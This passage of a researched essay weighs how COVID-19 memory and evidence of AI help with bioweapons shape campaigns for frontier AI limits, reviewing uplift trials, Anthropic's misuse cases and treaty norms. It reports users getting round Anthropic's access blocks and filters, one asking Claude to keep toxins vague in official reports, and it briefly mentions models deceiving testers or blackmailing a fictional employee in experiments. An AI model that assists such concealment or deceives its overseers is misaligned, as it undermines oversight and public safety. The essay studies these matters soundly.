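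Treating natural outbreaks and attacks as one problem affects government budgets and the division of work. In *Biodefense Blind Spot*, Junaid Nabi (2026) criticised the 2022 US National Biodefense Strategy for combining natural, accidental and deliberate threats in this way and spreading the work over fifteen agencies. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main federal public health agency, spends more than $500 million on genetic surveillance to find natural variants in patient samples. Nabi argued that detecting an attack in preparation would require monitoring orders for DNA and laboratory equipment, and he found that this receives almost no federal money. Deterring attackers also requires identifying them, a problem that doesn't arise with natural outbreaks, and the strategy didn't discuss how to do it.

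Nabi contrasted pandemic preparedness spending, which he put at about $20 billion in the 2024 fiscal year, with a proposed 35% cut to the federal centre that tests frontier AI models for biological risks. The contrast doesn't show that one programme took money from the other. Much of the $20 billion would also be useful after an attack, since patients need vaccines and hospital beds wherever a virus came from. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report on biological threats by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), uses COVID-19 more carefully. It treats the pandemic as a "stress test" of the systems for detecting outbreaks, and deals with AI models and DNA orders separately, under prevention.

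### Trust, party and money

Trust in the CDC has fallen a long way since the start of the pandemic, though COVID-19 accounts for only part of the fall. *Poll* (2026), by the health research organisation KFF, reports that 85% of Americans trusted the agency on the coronavirus in 2020 and 47% trusted it on vaccines in January 2026, though these were different questions. In Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Poll* (2026), which asked more generally about the agency's recommendations, trust stayed at around 75% from 2022 to 2025 and then dropped to 50% in a year.

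The KFF (2026) dashboard of past polls shows that Republicans lost trust during the pandemic, while Democrats lost it after Trump's re-election and the appointment of Robert F. Kennedy Jr. as health secretary. Harvard measured a fall in Democrats' trust from 92% to 34% between 2025 and 2026. An advocate would therefore be wrong to blame the whole decline on lockdowns.

Confidence in scientists matters especially for warnings about AI, because scientists give most of them. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's interest fell from 87% in April 2020 to 73% in October 2023. Among Republicans it fell from 85% to 61%. Despite the decline, majorities in both parties still had that confidence. The public judged journalists more harshly. 54% of Americans, including 80% of Republicans, thought the news media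 had exaggerated the risks of COVID-19.

Opinion on restrictions split by party too. Pew Research Center's *Americans' views on COVID-19 risk and the country's response to health emergencies* (2025) found that 62% of Republicans thought, in hindsight, that their area should have had fewer restrictions, compared with 15% of Democrats. The parties' views on the origin of the virus were close at first. A 2021 survey by Politico and Harvard, reported in The Week's *Poll*, found that belief in a laboratory origin was bipartisan. YouGov found a much wider gap in 2023, when it asked about a laboratory in China, and the gap has persisted.

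| Poll | Republicans who believed in a laboratory origin | Democrats who believed in it |
|---|---|---|
| Politico and Harvard, 2021 | 59% | 52% |
| YouGov, 2023 | 85% | 53% |
| YouGov, March 2025 | 80% | 47% |
| YouGov, May 2025 | 81% | 40% |

The first poll's question was worded differently, so some of the jump between 2021 and 2023 may be due to the wording. The dispute was still going on in July 2026, when Anthony Fauci, who had helped lead the federal response, refused to answer questions at a Senate hearing. Popli (2026) reported in *Fauci Pleads the Fifth at Senate Hearing on COVID* that Fauci accused the committee's Republican chairman, Rand Paul, of wanting him in prison.

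Public concern about COVID-19 has faded. In July 2020, 67% of Americans considered the coronavirus a major threat to public health, and by October 2024 only 21% did, according to Pew Research Center. Most of that drop is a reasonable response to a smaller danger. Funding to prepare for the next disease has also shrunk. Mark Suzman (2026) wrote in the *2026 Gates Foundation Annual Letter* that wealthy countries had withdrawn tens of billions of dollars from health and development. The US government dissolved its foreign aid agency and cut public health programmes at home. American preparedness against biological threats has also declined, according to a policy report that The Republic of Agora (2026) republished in February.

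Many Americans noticed these cuts. In a June 2026 survey, KFF (2026) found that 40% of adults thought the government was less prepared for a pandemic than in 2020, up from 26% in January 2025. Democrats accounted for most of the rise, while Republicans had grown more confident. In YouGov's polling, the share of Americans who wanted more preparation for future pandemics rose from 35% in June 2024 to 50% in March 2025, so public fatigue with the subject does not explain the cuts.

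### Precaution or suspicion

The memory of COVID-19 could plausibly strengthen or weaken a warning about AI. People who lived through a pandemic that governments were slow to stop may want governments to act early next time, or people who felt that experts had exaggerated may discount the next experts who ask them to give something up.

YouGov's March 2025 survey gives some support to the first guess. It found that 68% of Americans thought requiring masks indoors had been right, and 60% approved of the switch to remote schooling, up from 51% a year earlier. In another serious pandemic, 58% would favour requiring masks and 55% would favour banning large indoor events. These figures are high for measures with such a bad reputation. But support differs widely by party, with 83% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans favouring a future mask requirement.

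None of these polls tested whether the memory of COVID-19 changes what people think about AI. They measured opinions of the disease and of the officials who handled it, which may not predict opinions of limits on frontier AI. A limit on training AI models wouldn't close schools or require anything of most citizens, so even people who hated lockdowns might accept it. To test the effect properly, researchers would give one group a warning about AI that mentions COVID-19 and another group the same warning without it, then ask both whether they support limits.

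Until somebody runs such a test, it seems more likely that the effect depends on which argument the audience hears. A Republican who thinks Fauci's field caused the pandemic may distrust a scientist's forecast and still want the government to restrain laboratories that build dangerous things, which is roughly Borelli's position. Democrats, 79% of whom rated public health officials' response as good or excellent, are a better audience for the argument that governments should listen to experts sooner. A national campaign would have trouble using both arguments, because it would be blaming health officials while claiming that governments should have listened to them more.

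### The Day After and living memory of war

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigners against nuclear weapons in the 1980s had a more useful memory to draw on. Extinction was the weakest theme for mobilising people about AI in the researchers' message tests, so they had to explain why *The Day After*, a 1983 American television film about nuclear war, had affected opinion. Their explanation relies on the self-reference effect, the finding that people remember information better when they can relate it to themselves. Atomic bombs had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki within living memory, and far more people had lived through the firebombing of other cities in Europe and Asia. Nuclear war was therefore an extreme version of something that had already happened, whereas a takeover by AI resembles nothing in anyone's experience.

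Trippenbach and colleagues make this historical argument in a footnote and don't test it. It also doesn't fully fit the film's first audience. Most Americans in 1983 had never seen a bombed city, and many were too young to remember the war. They knew Hiroshima from photographs and school lessons. If those were enough for them, direct experience may matter less than Trippenbach and colleagues suppose.

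COVID-19 meets their condition better than the war did for Americans, since 63% of adults in Pew's survey believed they had had the disease. But it lacks a link to the thing campaigners want to limit. Hiroshima showed what a nuclear weapon does, and nobody disputed who had dropped it. Americans disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and AI had no part in any of the main accounts. For the biological example, the memory makes the last step, the spread of disease, vivid, but the link from an AI model to an outbreak remains as hard to believe as before. Campaigners who warn about loss of control get even less from the memory, unless they take up Borelli's comparison with a laboratory leak and accept the dispute over the virus's origin that comes with it.

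## Does AI help an attacker? The evidence behind the warning

Since 2023, researchers have been testing whether AI models could help someone cause an outbreak, and the results are mixed. AI models outscore most specialists on questions about virology, and beginners who use them answer far better than beginners who don't. But in the largest laboratory trial so far, beginners with AI finished the work about as rarely as beginners with only the internet. Doubters cite the laboratory trial, campaigners cite the test scores, and much of their disagreement is about which better resembles an attack.

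### What uplift means and how researchers measure it

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the internet and other existing tools. The comparison matters because a chatbot that repeats what a library already holds adds little, however alarming its answers look. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) treats this comparison as a basic principle of evaluation design. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Other papers use the word differently. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, defines uplift as AI doing complex research faster and with less need for human expertise, which includes a model working with hardly any human help. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reserves "real uplift" for cases where AI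 makes an untrained person competent at a complex technical task.

Researchers look for uplift in three ways. They can give a model an exam to measure what it knows on its own. They can ask people to write plans or answers, some with AI and some without, and have experts mark the results to measure how much a model helps people with written work. Or they can put people in a laboratory and see whether they can do the work.

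Testing a model with exam questions can exaggerate the danger, because a beginner may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. It can also understate the danger, because a real user could question a model for weeks. Laboratory trials avoid both problems, but they are expensive, so most have been very small. No trial covers a whole attack, because asking volunteers to prepare one would be unethical.

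### The first warnings and the first comparisons, 2023 and 2024

The exercise that first drew wide attention had no comparison group. In June 2023, a week after the Statement on AI Risk, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described a one-hour class exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Three groups of three or four people without scientific training asked chatbots, including GPT-4, how somebody might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four viruses that specialists also consider threats and gave the groups leads on obtaining them. Soice and colleagues concluded that chatbots would make such viruses "widely accessible as soon as they are credibly identified".

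Soice and colleagues acknowledged the weaknesses of their work. It was a classroom exercise without detailed records, the chatbots couldn't yet guide a beginner reliably through the whole process, and none of the four viruses was especially likely to cause a pandemic if released. No group worked with search engines alone, so the exercise couldn't measure uplift. It still gave campaigners a concrete story. The researchers also wanted outside specialists to evaluate every new model larger than GPT-3, a 2020 system, before the public could use it.

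RAND, an American research institute, compared attack planning with and without a chatbot. Its early findings, published in October 2023, suggested that chatbots could help somebody plan an attack. The full results followed in January 2024 in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). Small teams played the attackers, some with a chatbot and the internet and others with only the internet, and experts judged how workable their plans were. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares the published trials, reports that there were 15 teams and no significant difference between the two groups. DailyAI noted that the plans made with AI were marginally worse and that no team produced a workable one. Mouton warned that later models might still help attackers.

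OpenAI published a larger study six days after RAND announced its result. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people who had taken at least one university course in biology, and gave half of each group GPT-4 in addition to the internet. Everyone answered five written tasks about stages of a hypothetical attack, and the graders didn't know who had used AI. On a ten-point scale, AI raised accuracy by 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 among the others. Neither gain was statistically significant, and OpenAI called the effect "at most a mild uplift". It also said that participants had found dangerous information on the open internet more easily than expected, which leaves less for a chatbot to add.

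Walsh (2024) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that critics objected to a statistical correction that made it harder for a gain to count as significant. Researchers who test many outcomes at once use such corrections because some differences will appear by chance. That caution is sensible in a trial of a new drug but more doubtful in a safety test, where missing a real danger may do far more harm than raising a false alarm. OpenAI itself warned against relying on significance alone. Walsh, however, thought that even "mild uplift" might be an overstatement, since the participants had only looked for information and had not made anything.

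The RAND and OpenAI studies gave sceptics their first quantitative evidence. Both tested models that are now several generations old, so they show how the debate developed but provide little evidence of what current models can do.

### Exams that models pass and beginners who use them

In 2025 a group led by Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing catastrophic pandemics, released the Virology Capabilities Test. Virologists wrote and reviewed its 279 questions, many of which include an image. The questions are about what to do when laboratory work goes wrong, so they test practical judgement more than textbook knowledge. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), the best model outscored 94% of expert virologists, even on questions from the experts' own specialities.

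That result changed the debate, because sceptics had said that a chatbot couldn't help with troubleshooting. Companies were also seeing higher scores in their own tests. Anthropic called the stricter safeguards it put on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 a "precautionary decision" that followed from such scores. But the test deliberately leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of a new model, it measures knowledge relevant to the risk and not the ability to carry out an attack.

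Zhang and colleagues, from the company Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, then tested people using models. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments and gave them eight sets of difficult tasks, all on a computer. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Participants with AI could consult several leading models at once, and the others had only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with a plausible range from 2.63 to 6.87. Zhang and colleagues also had experts' scores for four of the sets, and beginners with AI beat the experts on three of them.

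Models working alone often did better than beginners using them, so the beginners were not getting the best results the models could produce. Almost 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting risky information despite the models' safeguards.

The figure of 4.16 should be read with care, because a multiple can look large when the starting score is low. Participants also knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried, and only ten people answered most of the written questions. Still, these problems are unlikely to explain all of an effect that size, which is much larger than anything the 2024 studies found.

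### The Active Site trial

The laboratory trial appeared in the same month, February 2026. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. Active Site, the research organisation that ran the trial, randomly assigned them to use the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. For eight weeks, participants spent four hours a day in an equipped laboratory, working alone on five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. The virus was harmless. Their only training was in safety and, for four hours, in how to use a chatbot.

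On the main measure, 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the three central tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, people with AI grew less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped.

The finer measures were more favorable to AI. People who had it did better on four of the five tasks and got further through the intermediate steps of nearly all of them. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI hindered people, to 2.62.

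So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result can't establish that AI gave no help, but it makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models made beginners several times more likely to succeed at a typical task, an effect the computer study might have led people to expect.

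The trial was harder than a real attempt in some ways and easier in others. An attacker could work for longer than eight weeks and study at home, which the rules of the trial forbade. But he would have to find a laboratory and materials, which Active Site supplied.

The trial included Claude Opus 4. When Anthropic released that model, the company's chief scientist said that a user might be able to make something like COVID. Participants had access to the model without its filters, and their completion rate was no better than with a search engine. He was describing a risk that Anthropic couldn't rule out, and the trial was too small to rule it out either. But listeners probably took his statement as a stronger claim.

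### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

A reanalysis in November 2026 made the trial harder to interpret. For *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND read participants' notebooks and chatbot conversations. They concentrated on one task that began with a choice people could make at a desk, where a chatbot ought to be most useful. Active Site had counted 56 people with AI as choosing correctly, but only 12 of them went on to succeed in the lab, so lack of manual skill looked like the main obstacle.

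The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had ordered the right materials along with several wrong ones, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 started the practical work with a choice that could succeed. Among those 29, the success rate in that work was as high as 41%, compared with about 21% overall. The chatbots had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

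The 41% is an upper bound, because people who chose correctly were perhaps more able in general, and some of the others would have failed at the lab work anyway. The finding still weakens the most reassuring interpretation of the trial, since better models can fix bad advice more easily than they can fix poor lab technique.

| Trial | Participants | Kind of task | Result with AI, compared with the internet alone |
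|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Planning | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts, 50 students | Written answers | 0.88 and 0.25 points higher out of 10, not significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 people | Laboratory | No evidence of uplift |
| Pilot study, 2025 | 10 people | Laboratory | Slightly better, but too few people to tell |
| Scale AI and SecureBio, 2026 | 57 beginners | Questions and coding on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate |
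| Active Site, 2026 | 153 beginners | Laboratory, eight weeks | 5.2% finished, compared with 6.6% |

All of the laboratory trials used models from 2025 or earlier. Tests of newer models have mostly been done on computers, and some no longer involve a beginner. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three tests that OpenAI reported in November 2026. The model had to predict the results of 21 unpublished experiments, invent new methods for problems in computational biology, and carry out as much as it could of a simulated laboratory project by itself, using harmless organisms. If a model can direct laboratory equipment, the user's skill matters less, and trials of beginners will measure the wrong thing.

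### Viruses designed by AI

Biologists also worry about AI systems other than chatbots. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) distinguished chatbots from biological design tools, which specialists train on biological data to propose new molecules or genetic sequences. Chatbots could let more people do what experts already can, while design tools could let experts do things they can't do now.

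Design tools have since advanced a long way. In August 2026 a Stanford team reported using generative AI to design a working virus unlike any in nature. In *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, Bettelheim and Owens (2026) called this the first such case. The virus attacks bacteria, not people, and doctors may one day use such viruses against infections that antibiotics can't cure. Bettelheim and Owens also reported that researchers from Johns Hopkins, Oxford and other universities had warned that developers often release biological AI models without even basic safety checks.

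The Stanford result is strong evidence that AI can produce new biology, but specialists with a well-equipped laboratory did the work, so it is not evidence that an untrained person could do the same. A campaigner who mentions the designed virus and a loner with a chatbot in the same sentence is combining the abilities of the most skilled people with the motives of the least skilled. The two cases also call for different remedies, because university groups build some design tools at modest cost, and rules written for the largest general-purpose models might not cover them.

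### The tacit-knowledge objection

The most serious objection to the biological example concerns tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain from laboratory work and that written instructions don't convey.

The argument begins with the claim that making a biological weapon depends on skill of this kind, and the history of weapons programmes supports it. The Soviet Union's secret programme, Biopreparat, had state funding and thousands of scientists. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley showed that even there, moving a production process from one site to another could take years, although written instructions and experienced staff went with it. Mouton and colleagues point to Aum Shinrikyo, a cult with plenty of money and some trained scientists, which tried and failed to make biological weapons before its nerve gas attack in Tokyo.

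The next claim is that people learn such skill slowly and from each other. Soviet scientists had institutes full of colleagues to copy, while a loner has nobody. On this view, a chatbot can give him only words and pictures, which won't help if words were never what he lacked. Kaczynski, the Unabomber, taught himself to make bombs in a cabin, but on this view nobody could do the same with a disease.

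The historical evidence is weaker than it looks. The state programmes wanted weapons that an army could store, transport and use on a battlefield, which is harder than releasing something contagious once. Their extreme secrecy also kept their own scientists from sharing what they knew. The cult that failed in the 1990s is a single case, from a time when biological work was harder than it is now.

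In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four colleagues at SecureBio dispute the claim that practical skill is slow to learn. They argue that the term "tacit knowledge" covers very different abilities. They say basic manual techniques take days to learn with a supervisor and weeks without one, while carrying out a whole procedure in the right order takes weeks to months. Adapting a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years. In their view, the simplest route to harm needs only the easier skills, which American universities alone teach to more than 100,000 biology graduates a year.

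The trial at Active Site partly supports Jia and colleagues. Its designers had expected beginners to fail at keeping cells alive, because the task relies on touch and judgement, but more than half of the group without AI managed it. However, only about one person in seventeen finished the main sequence of tasks. The students Jia and colleagues count also had teachers to help them. A person working alone would almost certainly run into something unexpected, and dealing with it would take the skills that Jia and colleagues describe as slow to learn.

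The underlying disagreement is over whether the simplest route to harm needs expert judgement. Jia and colleagues say it doesn't, but they would have to describe the route to prove it.

Another reply sets aside the untrained loner. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than beginners, because they can ask precise questions and recognise a bad answer. In OpenAI's study the biologists gained more than the students, but they also had a version of GPT-4 that refused fewer questions. In 2026 Anthropic reported a trial of its Claude Mythos Preview model with biologists who held doctorates. Those with the model produced significantly better plans than those with only the internet, although none of the plans was fully workable.

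The culprit in Amodei's story, a man with a motive and no training, is the easiest attacker for a campaign to describe, but the laboratory evidence that AI helps is weakest for him. The evidence is better for a disaffected graduate student or a state laboratory, though audiences know less about such people, and Amodei himself argues that trained people rarely want to commit mass murder.

### Anthropic's five cases

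Nearly all of this evidence comes from volunteers, but on 10 September 2026 Anthropic published evidence from actual users. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) included five cases, found between December 2025 and August 2026, of people using Claude in ways that "could support biological weapons development". As far as Anthropic knew, no other company had published anything like it.

The users in all five cases were working scientists, not loners or terrorists. In most of the cases, Anthropic linked the research to state programmes or military institutions. The scientists had disguised their locations because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude where they work.

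- In one case, Anthropic's filters blocked a grant application for gain-of-function research on a virus. The company traced it to a service that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to AI models.
- A researcher spent weeks planning experiments on an animal virus that might adapt to mammals. The filters had restricted this user to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged their help to be mainly clerical.
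- A customer of another reseller had Claude write a complete grant application for research on how a group of viruses resists the immune system. It took about an hour.
- The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins, and the stated aims were mostly medical. In one of them, the researcher told Claude to keep the substances vague in official progress reports.

Anthropic did not accuse anyone of building a weapon. "We do not assert that they intended harm," it wrote, adding that in technical fields like these it is "not possible to reliably identify the intent of the user". Much of biology is dual-use, meaning the same work can serve medicine or weapons. Several states pursued botulinum toxin as a weapon, and doctors now use it, as Botox, to treat migraine. Scientists may not know the purpose of their work either. Most of Biopreparat's researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive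 science. When Anthropic examined a month of activity linked to institutions in hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts and considered most of them ordinary civilian science.

The company took the cases as evidence that states of concern use its models for dual-use research, but said explicitly that they were not evidence that an attack with Claude's help was imminent.

Some readers made stronger claims than Anthropic had. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reported that scientists had used the models "to develop biological weapons". Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official responsible for biological defence, had reviewed the report before its release. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, he called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological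 weapons developers" using leading AI models. That is a claim about who the users were and what they wanted, which Anthropic said it couldn't establish. The public can't tell whether Weber knew more than the company published or was drawing on his experience of such programmes.

Other specialists used the cases to raise concerns about oversight. Céline Gounder, an infectious disease doctor, wrote in *Anthropic report* (2026) that she was "very, very worried", mainly because no law had required Anthropic to act. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told Bettelheim and Owens that the public needs to know that somebody is reviewing the most powerful models for national security risks.

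Most of the doubters were questioning something broader. The disclosure came out in the same week as the online panic about extinction. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina asked whether the alarm was accurate or partly a way to promote AI before a share sale, and guessed that the truth was somewhere in between. Quite a few scientists think that existing safeguards are enough, according to *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review.

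The cases show that scientists in places where Anthropic blocks access want its models badly enough to get round the block, and that filters designed for known weapons let much ambiguous research through. We can learn little from them about uplift, because nobody knows what these scientists would have done without Claude. They also fit the standard example poorly, because that example involves a man with a chatbot subscription, not a state laboratory with trained staff.

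### Evidence that nobody can publish

An information hazard is a true piece of information whose publication could help someone do harm. The biological example involves many of them. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, countries, agents and techniques in its five cases. OpenAI withheld its tasks and marking scheme in 2024. In 2023, Amodei had offered senators a private briefing on Anthropic's first study. These were reasonable decisions.

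Safety concerns skew the public evidence. Soice and colleagues published their exercise because they judged that its viruses were unlikely to cause a pandemic. If the chatbots had named a likelier one, the case for withholding the results would have been stronger. The Virology Capabilities Test avoids explicitly hazardous questions, and Active Site used a harmless virus. Published evidence is therefore mostly about things that are safe to discuss, and the most frightening findings, if they exist, remain inside companies and governments.

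An outsider who sees weak public evidence can't tell whether stronger evidence is being held back or doesn't exist. A company that says it knows more than it can reveal may be truthful or exaggerating, and listeners have no way to know which.

Evidence about loss of control is easier to publish. When a model deceives its testers or blackmails a fictional employee, researchers can usually release the whole exchange, and other laboratories can repeat the experiment. A pandemic is easier to picture, but campaigners can't document AI's contribution to the risk as fully, so they ask the public to take somebody's word for it.

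People differ in how much they trust those who hold the evidence, and the companies that hold most of it also sell the AI models. Some arrangements reduce the need for trust without revealing anything dangerous. Active Site registered its main measure before its study started, and the people who assessed the results didn't know which participants had used AI. It also asked an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts whether publication was safe. But two of the funders had a representative on the board, and one of those funders was the Frontier Model Forum, which the leading AI companies set up. A government institute that can test models itself and report a plain verdict would give people another source, though they would have to trust the government instead.

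A campaign loses credibility most quickly when it claims more than the published evidence supports and hints at secrets to fill the gap. If it reports the disappointing laboratory result alongside the impressive test scores and explains why they differ, its warning will be less frightening, but a hostile expert will find less in it to attack.

### Warnings that arrive early

In June 2023 Soice and colleagues warned that chatbots would soon put pandemic viruses within reach of untrained people. A month later Amodei gave the Senate his forecast of two to three years. RAND also issued an early warning, but three months later it reported finding no difference. In 2025 Anthropic said it could no longer rule out the danger. In September 2026, according to Bettelheim and Owens, the Institute for Security and Technology found that 70% of more than 100 national security experts thought AI meaningfully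 raised the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or would do so within two to three years, the same interval Amodei gave in 2023.

Most of these warnings were conditional, so the lack of an attack doesn't refute them. Models did improve roughly as Amodei expected, at least on tests. An early warning can also make the attack it predicts less likely by prompting companies to add filters. But nobody can count the attacks that filters prevented, so people who issue warnings can give this explanation after every year without an attack, whether or not they were right.

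The warnings have also shifted from beginners to experts. Fear of what beginners could do drove the 2023 warnings and the safeguards on Claude Opus 4. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that tests had "clearly showed" Opus 4 to be well below the level at which it could meaningfully help a sophisticated user, and that it could no longer give that assurance for its newest models. This is consistent with the earlier safeguards, since helping a beginner copy something known and helping an expert make something new are different abilities with different thresholds. But people who follow the news casually will think a model Anthropic once called worrying was harmless.

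Specialists have overestimated, too. Before the Active Site trial, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish, and both figures were far too high. The error may be specific to beginners in laboratories, where almost everyone misjudged how hard the work is, but it's still a reason for campaigners to avoid naming a year. Another year without an attack wouldn't contradict a claim such as "companies can no longer rule this out", but it would contradict a prediction that an attack would happen by then. The most useful new evidence would be a repeat of the Active Site trial with late-2026 models, enough participants to detect a doubling of the odds, and a group who already have some training.

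## Extending the ban on biological weapons to AI

Governments agreed decades ago that biological weapons are wrong, and even those that broke the ban denied doing so. Campaigners for limits on frontier AI can therefore present those limits as an extension of a rule that almost everyone already accepts.

### How campaigners graft one norm onto another

Political scientists call this norm grafting, which means winning acceptance for a new standard by presenting it as an extension of one people already accept. The term comes from Richard Price's *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), a study of the campaign against anti-personnel landmines. When six organisations launched the campaign in 1992, most armies regarded mines as ordinary equipment. Price found that the campaigners relied heavily on two old principles of the law of war, that soldiers must distinguish fighters from civilians and that weapons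 must not cause needless suffering. Mines injure soldiers and civilians alike, and they go on maiming people for years after a war ends. Campaigners also drew on the horror people already felt at poison gas by calling mines weapons of mass destruction in slow motion. In December 1997 more than 120 states signed a treaty banning them.

Price described other techniques, such as making governments explain in public why they needed mines, which moved the burden of proof from the campaigners to the armies.

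In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, published the same year, Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink argued more generally that a new norm spreads more easily when it fits existing ones. They added that the fit is seldom obvious, so norm entrepreneurs, the people or groups who try to persuade states and the public to accept a new standard of conduct, have to build the connection themselves. The claim is hard to use for prediction, since a clever campaigner can find some old norm to cite for almost anything. Linking a new norm to an old one also doesn't guarantee that every state will accept it or keep to it. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and in 2025 five states that border Russia gave notice that they were leaving it.

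The landmine campaigners had a logical argument as well as rhetoric. Mines can't distinguish soldiers from civilians, so anyone who accepted the existing rule against indiscriminate weapons had a reason to accept a ban on mines. A frontier AI model isn't a biological weapon, so campaigners who cite the ban on biological weapons need a longer argument for limits on frontier AI.

### The norms they can borrow

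In the Geneva Protocol of 1925, governments promised not to use poison gas or germs against each other in war. The Protocol didn't ban owning these weapons, and many governments reserved the right to retaliate in kind. Japan, which had signed the Protocol but not ratified it, killed thousands of people in China with plague and other diseases during the Second World War. Nobody has used disease in war on that scale since. The Protocol provides for no inspectors, although the UN Secretary-General can send a team to investigate an alleged attack.

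The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 went further and banned the weapons themselves. The Washington Times (2025) put its membership at 189 states. Instead of listing forbidden germs, its drafters banned biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Specialists call this the general purpose criterion. A laboratory may keep a deadly pathogen to develop a vaccine, but keeping the same pathogen to spread disease is illegal. Because the ban depends on purpose, the drafters didn't have to foresee new technology, and a biological weapon that somebody designs with a chatbot is already illegal.

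Two other articles matter for AI. Article III forbids states to help anyone, including private groups, acquire biological weapons. Article IV requires each state to "prohibit and prevent" their development on its territory. Richard Guthrie (2025), who reports daily on the treaty's meetings for a network of non-governmental organisations, stresses that this duty covers everything that happens within a state, not only what its government does. He adds that a country can host companies that contribute to weapons programmes without its government knowing. The duty of the United States therefore extends to American AI companies.

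Verification is the treaty's weak point. Inspectors can check a nuclear or chemical plant by comparing what goes in with what comes out, but this doesn't work well for living organisms, which reproduce and die. In 1993 a panel of government experts identified 21 possible ways of checking compliance. Negotiators then worked on a binding agreement until 2001, when the United States rejected it. That left only a yearly return in which each government describes its own relevant activities. By December 2025, a record 117 states had sent one in for that year, but nobody has the job of checking them.

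The Soviet Union, one of the three governments responsible for looking after the treaty, committed the worst known violation of it. Within about two years of the treaty opening for signature, the Soviet government had set up Biopreparat, which developed biological weapons while posing as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western officials learned the programme's true size only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. Some of the programme's leaders had assumed that the Americans were cheating too, and no inspector could show them otherwise.

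Andrew Weber, the former Pentagon official who reviewed Anthropic's five cases, told The New York Times that Russia, China and North Korea still develop weapons that the treaty prohibits. The US government has been more guarded about China. According to The Washington Times (2025), an American arms control official spoke of "compliance concerns" over Chinese toxin research that has possible peaceful uses. Still, the treaty seems to have helped. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), from Guthrie's own reporting service, credits it with a major part in preventing the spread of biological weapons that many commentators had feared.

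Security Council Resolution 1540 comes closest to covering the kind of attacker described in warnings about AI. It obliges every UN member to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. The Council adopted it in 2004, after investigators exposed a Pakistani scientist's black market in nuclear technology. A committee collects reports from governments but can't carry out inspections. Guthrie's explanations for why national controls on biological weapons remain patchy include crowded parliamentary timetables and a lack of money to enforce existing laws.

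Scientists have also restrained themselves. In 1974 a group led by the American biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain gene-splicing experiments until they understood the dangers, and as far as anyone knows they all did. About 140 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The US government then made such rules a condition of its research grants. Scientists generally complied, but the organisers had kept biological weapons off the agenda. Rivalry between states has affected later codes of conduct. In 2022 American diplomats supported endorsing the Tianjin guidelines, a code for life scientists named after the Chinese city. CBW Events reported that by August 2026 they wanted to delete the reference to it.

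### From a banned purpose to a limited capability

The argument that takes campaigners from these norms to frontier limits has four steps:

1. States have banned biological weapons.
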